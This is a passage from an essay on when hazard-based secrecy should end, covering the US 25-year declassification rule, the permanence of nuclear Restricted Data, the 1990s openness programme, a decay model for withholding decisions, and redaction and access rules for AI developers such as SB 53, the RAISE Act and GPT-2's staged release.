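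Sceptics doubt that the laboratories' figures measure research progress. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate how much work Claude led. The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes, since a person may still choose the problem and find the mistakes. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI had needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

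An independent test also supports this conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the laboratories may have better models than Opus 4.8. Scores on Epoch's index have also climbed at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, which suggests that research is not already speeding up sharply, though a speed-up that began this summer might not show yet.

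Followers can also use AI to build their next models. If GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the same coding as the closed models, the second assumption in the example fails. The lag widens only if unreleased models speed up research much more than the best open ones do. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same research problems, but outsiders can't run the unreleased models.

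## How hazard-based secrecy can be made to end

Secrecy protects insiders less if it ends at a known time, because outsiders can then check old decisions and learn the subject from the files. The United States sets such a time for ordinary government secrets but not for Restricted Data.

### The 25-year rule

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials who classify military, diplomatic or intelligence information must decide at the start on a date or event that will end the secrecy. If they can't, the default is 10 years, which they may extend to 25. The order also contains the sentence "No information may remain classified indefinitely", a principle the White House presented as new.

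Records of permanent historical value lose their secrecy automatically once they are more than 25 years old, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency that wants to keep a record secret for longer must show that it fits one of nine categories, apply to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel at least a year ahead, and describe the damage that release would do. The test is stricter at 50 and 75 years. A notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) lists 32 agencies, commands and offices with exemptions at 25 years, but only seven with exemptions at 75.

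With the panel's permission, agencies can also write an exemption into a classification guide in advance, which allows new documents to stay secret for up to 50 years after they are created. ISOO (2025) described this as a clarification of existing rules. The 25-year rule was unchanged in the August 2026 notice.

In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools to speed up classifying and declassifying documents. The Air Force, which developed the tools, had reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

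Presidents can also release secrets at their discretion. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported fears that this would expose intelligence secrets. A discretionary release can come sooner than the rule would require, but outsiders have no date to wait for, and an official can choose to release only what helps the government.

### Why Restricted Data has no date

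The presidential order does not override the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy explained in the Federal Register (2018) that Restricted Data "is never automatically declassified due to its sensitivity".

Weapon designs are sensitive enough to justify an exemption from automatic declassification, but the ordinary rules already provide one. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction may stay secret for up to 75 years. The Atomic Energy Act sets no end date for the secrecy of these concepts or of anything else covered by the words "all data", however harmless it has become.

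### The openness programme of the 1990s

As energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary tried to shrink the category of born-secret information. In December 1993 she disclosed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests. Her department later published the remaining secret dates and explosive yields of American tests, the size and location of its plutonium stocks, and records of radiation experiments and pollution from weapons plants.

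The releases also brought in information from abroad. O'Leary asked Russia for a similar account of its tests, and in July 1996 Russia's atomic energy minister gave her the first one his country had produced. Officials could easily leave this benefit of openness out of C, the harm done by withholding. But Britain and France had concerns about parts of the programme, according to the Openness Advisory Panel's *Responsible Openness* (1997), a report by outside advisers to the department.

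A 1995 National Research Council report had urged the department to build high fences around narrow areas, guarding a few real secrets strictly and releasing the rest. The advisory panel agreed, arguing that protecting too much spreads money and attention thinly, and that staff take the rules less seriously when the rules cover trivia.

The department also asked some 50 technical and policy experts from its weapons complex to review everything it classified. They proposed releasing information in more than 100 technical areas and judged that none of it would threaten national security. The advisory panel had expected such people to be cautious. Their proposals suggest that insiders don't always exaggerate the danger, though they may have been more willing to propose releases because they were judging whole subjects together, so no one person would take the blame for a particular document.

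The panel went further and recommended that Congress amend the Act so that information became classified only when the government decided to classify it, which would have ended the born-secret rule. The panel left the timing to the energy secretary, and Congress never made the change.

Budget cuts left the programme short of staff, reducing the number of headquarters employees authorised to declassify Restricted Data from 35 to 26. By the department's own count, in 1996 it finally declassified more documents than it created, but it still held nearly 310 million classified pages. The lack of a deadline also delayed the review of nuclear records. The department had begun a large review of documents containing Restricted Data in 1994, but after President Clinton's 1995 order set a deadline for ordinary secrets, it switched to reviewing those instead. It returned to nuclear records only in August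 1996.

### The backlash

Some Republicans in Congress, including Representative Curt Weldon, later accused O'Leary of weakening nuclear security. But the lasting change came from other agencies' accidental releases, not from anything she chose to publish. Clinton's order let agencies release old files without reading them, and some of those files contained nuclear weapons information.

Since 17 October 1998, Congress has barred agencies from declassifying records covered by the automatic declassification rule until someone has checked them page by page for Restricted Data, unless officials have found the records highly unlikely to contain any. A 1999 law extended the search to records that agencies had already opened. In December 2025 Congress restated the page-by-page rule in the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*. The Code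 of Federal Regulations requires agencies to certify that they have done the check when they transfer records to the National Archives.

Because of the nuclear exception, many old diplomatic and military files that should open without review under the ordinary rule now have to wait to be reviewed.

### The withholding rule over time

An end date can also come from the rule for withholding, (1 − q) × Δp × H > C. The chance q that dangerous users learn the secret anyway usually grows with time. Suppose it follows

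q = 1 − e^(−rt)

where t is the number of years and r is how fast the secret spreads. If r is 0.2, dangerous users who still lack the information have about an 18 per cent chance of getting it in any one year. Take Δp × H as 1,000 and C as 200. The left side of the rule is then 1,000 × e^(−0.2t), which falls to 200 when

t = ln(1,000 / 200) / 0.2 ≈ 8 years

Before that point the rule favours secrecy, and afterwards it favours release. But the date depends on who estimates the numbers.

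| Estimate | r | Δp × H | C | Years until release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 8 |
| Danger three times as great | 0.2 | 3,000 | 200 | 14 |
| Only a tenth of the cost counted | 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Secret spreads half as fast | 0.1 | 1,000 | 200 | 16 |
| Secret spreads a quarter as fast | 0.05 | 1,000 | 200 | 32 |
| Danger tripled, a tenth of the cost, half the speed | 0.1 | 3,000 | 20 | 50 |

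Tripling the danger adds five or six years to the period of secrecy, while halving r doubles the period, whatever the other numbers are. An insider who wants a secret to last therefore gains most by claiming that nobody else is close to finding it. Outsiders have trouble disputing this because the evidence is often secret too, like the 1977 Livermore letter that Ray Kidder sent to Hans Bethe.

Outsiders could still check such claims afterwards if an agency had to record its estimate of r when it classified a subject. They could compare the estimate with the date when another country or company found the same thing. A single case would prove little, because real secrets tend to become public suddenly, as the hydrogen bomb's did with Charles Hansen's letter. A long series of cases would show whether the agency's estimates were consistently too low.

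The same calculation gives much shorter periods for AI. If other developers match a withheld ability after six months on average, r is 2 per year and the left side falls to 200 after about ten months. Six months is a reasonable example because Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, but C and H are as uncertain for AI as for weapons.

### Dates, proof, review and disclosure

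An expiry date ends secrecy even if no one reviews the information. But the date may arrive while the information is still dangerous, so officials need exemptions, and these can grow until few secrets expire on schedule.

A rule can place the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy. Under the presidential order, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure could cause, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. For Restricted Data, the burden falls on whoever wants the information released.

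Reviewers with no stake in the secret can test the justification for keeping it, if they have the power and time. The National Archives holds many old records but often cannot declassify them, because it has to send them back to the agencies that created them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper proposes letting the Archives decide whether to declassify old records. She also proposes making agencies spend a tenth of their classification costs on declassification, and imposing financial penalties on the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify.

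The appeals panel has the power to declassify documents but too little time to hear all its cases. In ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the office's director, Michael Thomas, said that more than half of the roughly 1,200 pending appeals exist because an agency missed its deadline to answer. Under rules he signed in August 2026, the panel will vote on whether to send such cases back to the agencies, and its staff will track whether the agencies answer. This may shorten the queue, but a document still stays secret when an agency misses its deadline. Releasing the document in those cases would give agencies a stronger incentive to answer, but it would sometimes release dangerous information by mistake.

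When officials must say what they withheld and why, outsiders learn what to ask for, even though nothing is released. At Hanford, where the government made plutonium, a list of only the titles of classified documents substantially helped researchers estimate how much radiation local people had received. The Openness Advisory Panel also described the problems that arose without such a list in a lawsuit over pollution from the Rocky Flats weapons plant. In December 1995, the Energy Department estimated that it had to review 11,000 pages. By February the estimate was 670,000. The court held the department in contempt for missing its deadline, the plaintiffs accused it of knowingly making false statements, and both sides eventually agreed that most of the search had been a waste.

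### Redaction laws for AI developers

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety frameworks, lets developers remove material from their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years.

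The clause addresses the problem of mixed motives that came up with GPT-4 and with METR's report on Anthropic by requiring developers in California to give their reason for withholding something. But the law accepts trade secrets and public safety equally as reasons, so a company that withholds something only to stay ahead of its rivals can say so without breaking any rule.

SB 53 also sets no date for publishing the redacted text. A developer may delete it after five years, and outsiders could then never check whether the redaction was justified. By contrast, a government agency must preserve ordinary secret records of permanent historical value until the public can see them.

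New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets developers redact what they publish. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let state officials read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions required by federal law. It would also have required the developer to keep the full text for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterward. The legislature later rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's. Access for officials would let someone outside the company review the protocol, but it would not set a date for releasing the redacted text to the public.

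### GPT-2 and the restrictions of 2026

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news and spam. It promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

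OpenAI had set a date to reconsider withholding GPT-2, without promising to release it, and this suited a danger that nobody could yet measure. Outside researchers studied each version before OpenAI published the next. In August 2019 two computer science graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding, so by November continued secrecy would have protected little. But the timetable depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and the company never published the parameters of its next model, GPT-3.

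The clearest time limit in 2026 came from a June executive order in which President Trump asked developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the scheme is voluntary and that a classified test decides which models it covers, so outsiders may not know which models are delayed. The limit applies only to the delay, and whatever the agencies learn about a model can stay secret.

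The laboratories' own restrictions have no comparable publicly known end date. OpenAI said it planned to widen access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, but that statement set no deadline. Anthropic could end the limits on Mythos after a specific event, such as the release of an open-weight model that attacks software equally well. After such a release, the limits would still inconvenience legitimate users but would hardly slow an attacker.

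### Dangers that do not fade

Some information stays dangerous however old it is. In June 1991 international inspectors in Iraq photographed trucks carrying 60-ton magnets away from a military site. The magnets belonged to calutrons, uranium enrichment machines that the Manhattan Project had used and the nuclear powers had long since abandoned for more efficient methods. Iraq had chosen them because they suited inexperienced engineers. When its attempts to improve certain key parts failed, its scientists went back to the original American design. The Openness Advisory Panel concluded from this that the oldest and simplest nuclear weapon designs may interest a new nuclear state most.

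The curve for q is based on the assumption that dangerous users gradually learn the secret, but new dangerous users who don't know it keep appearing. For them, r may be close to zero, which would keep the left side of the rule near 1,000 indefinitely. In that case, a fixed expiry date would release the information while it could still do harm.

| Device | If officials do nothing | If the danger never fades |
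|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The secret ends | Releases dangerous information unless someone grants an exemption |
| Burden of proof | The secret ends unless someone renews the case for it | Still works, because officials can make the case again |
| Review by people with no stake | The secret lasts until they reach it | Still works, because reviewers can confirm the secrecy |
| Duty to say what was withheld and why | The secret lasts, but outsiders know of it | Still works unless the description is itself dangerous |

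A date can still work when the danger has not faded if it triggers a new decision instead of a release. The other three devices do not depend on the danger fading. The duty to disclose is the weakest of the three when a hint is enough to help an attacker, as the warning about encryption may have been in December 2026. In that case, a developer could give the full description to a cleared body and publish only the number of things it had withheld.

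A design can stay secret permanently even if the decisions around it are made public. O'Leary published the dates and yields of American tests without publishing any warhead's design. Information about the encryption weaknesses could be divided in the same way. The method may need protection for as long as the messages that adversaries have already copied remain sensitive, but the companies could say much sooner when they found it, whom they told and how long the government took to act.

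Renewing every secret page by page would be impossible, since the Energy Department's reviewers could not read all its files even once. But 50 experts had nearly finished reviewing its classification policy subject by subject after about two years, and a department could repeat that kind of review every decade.
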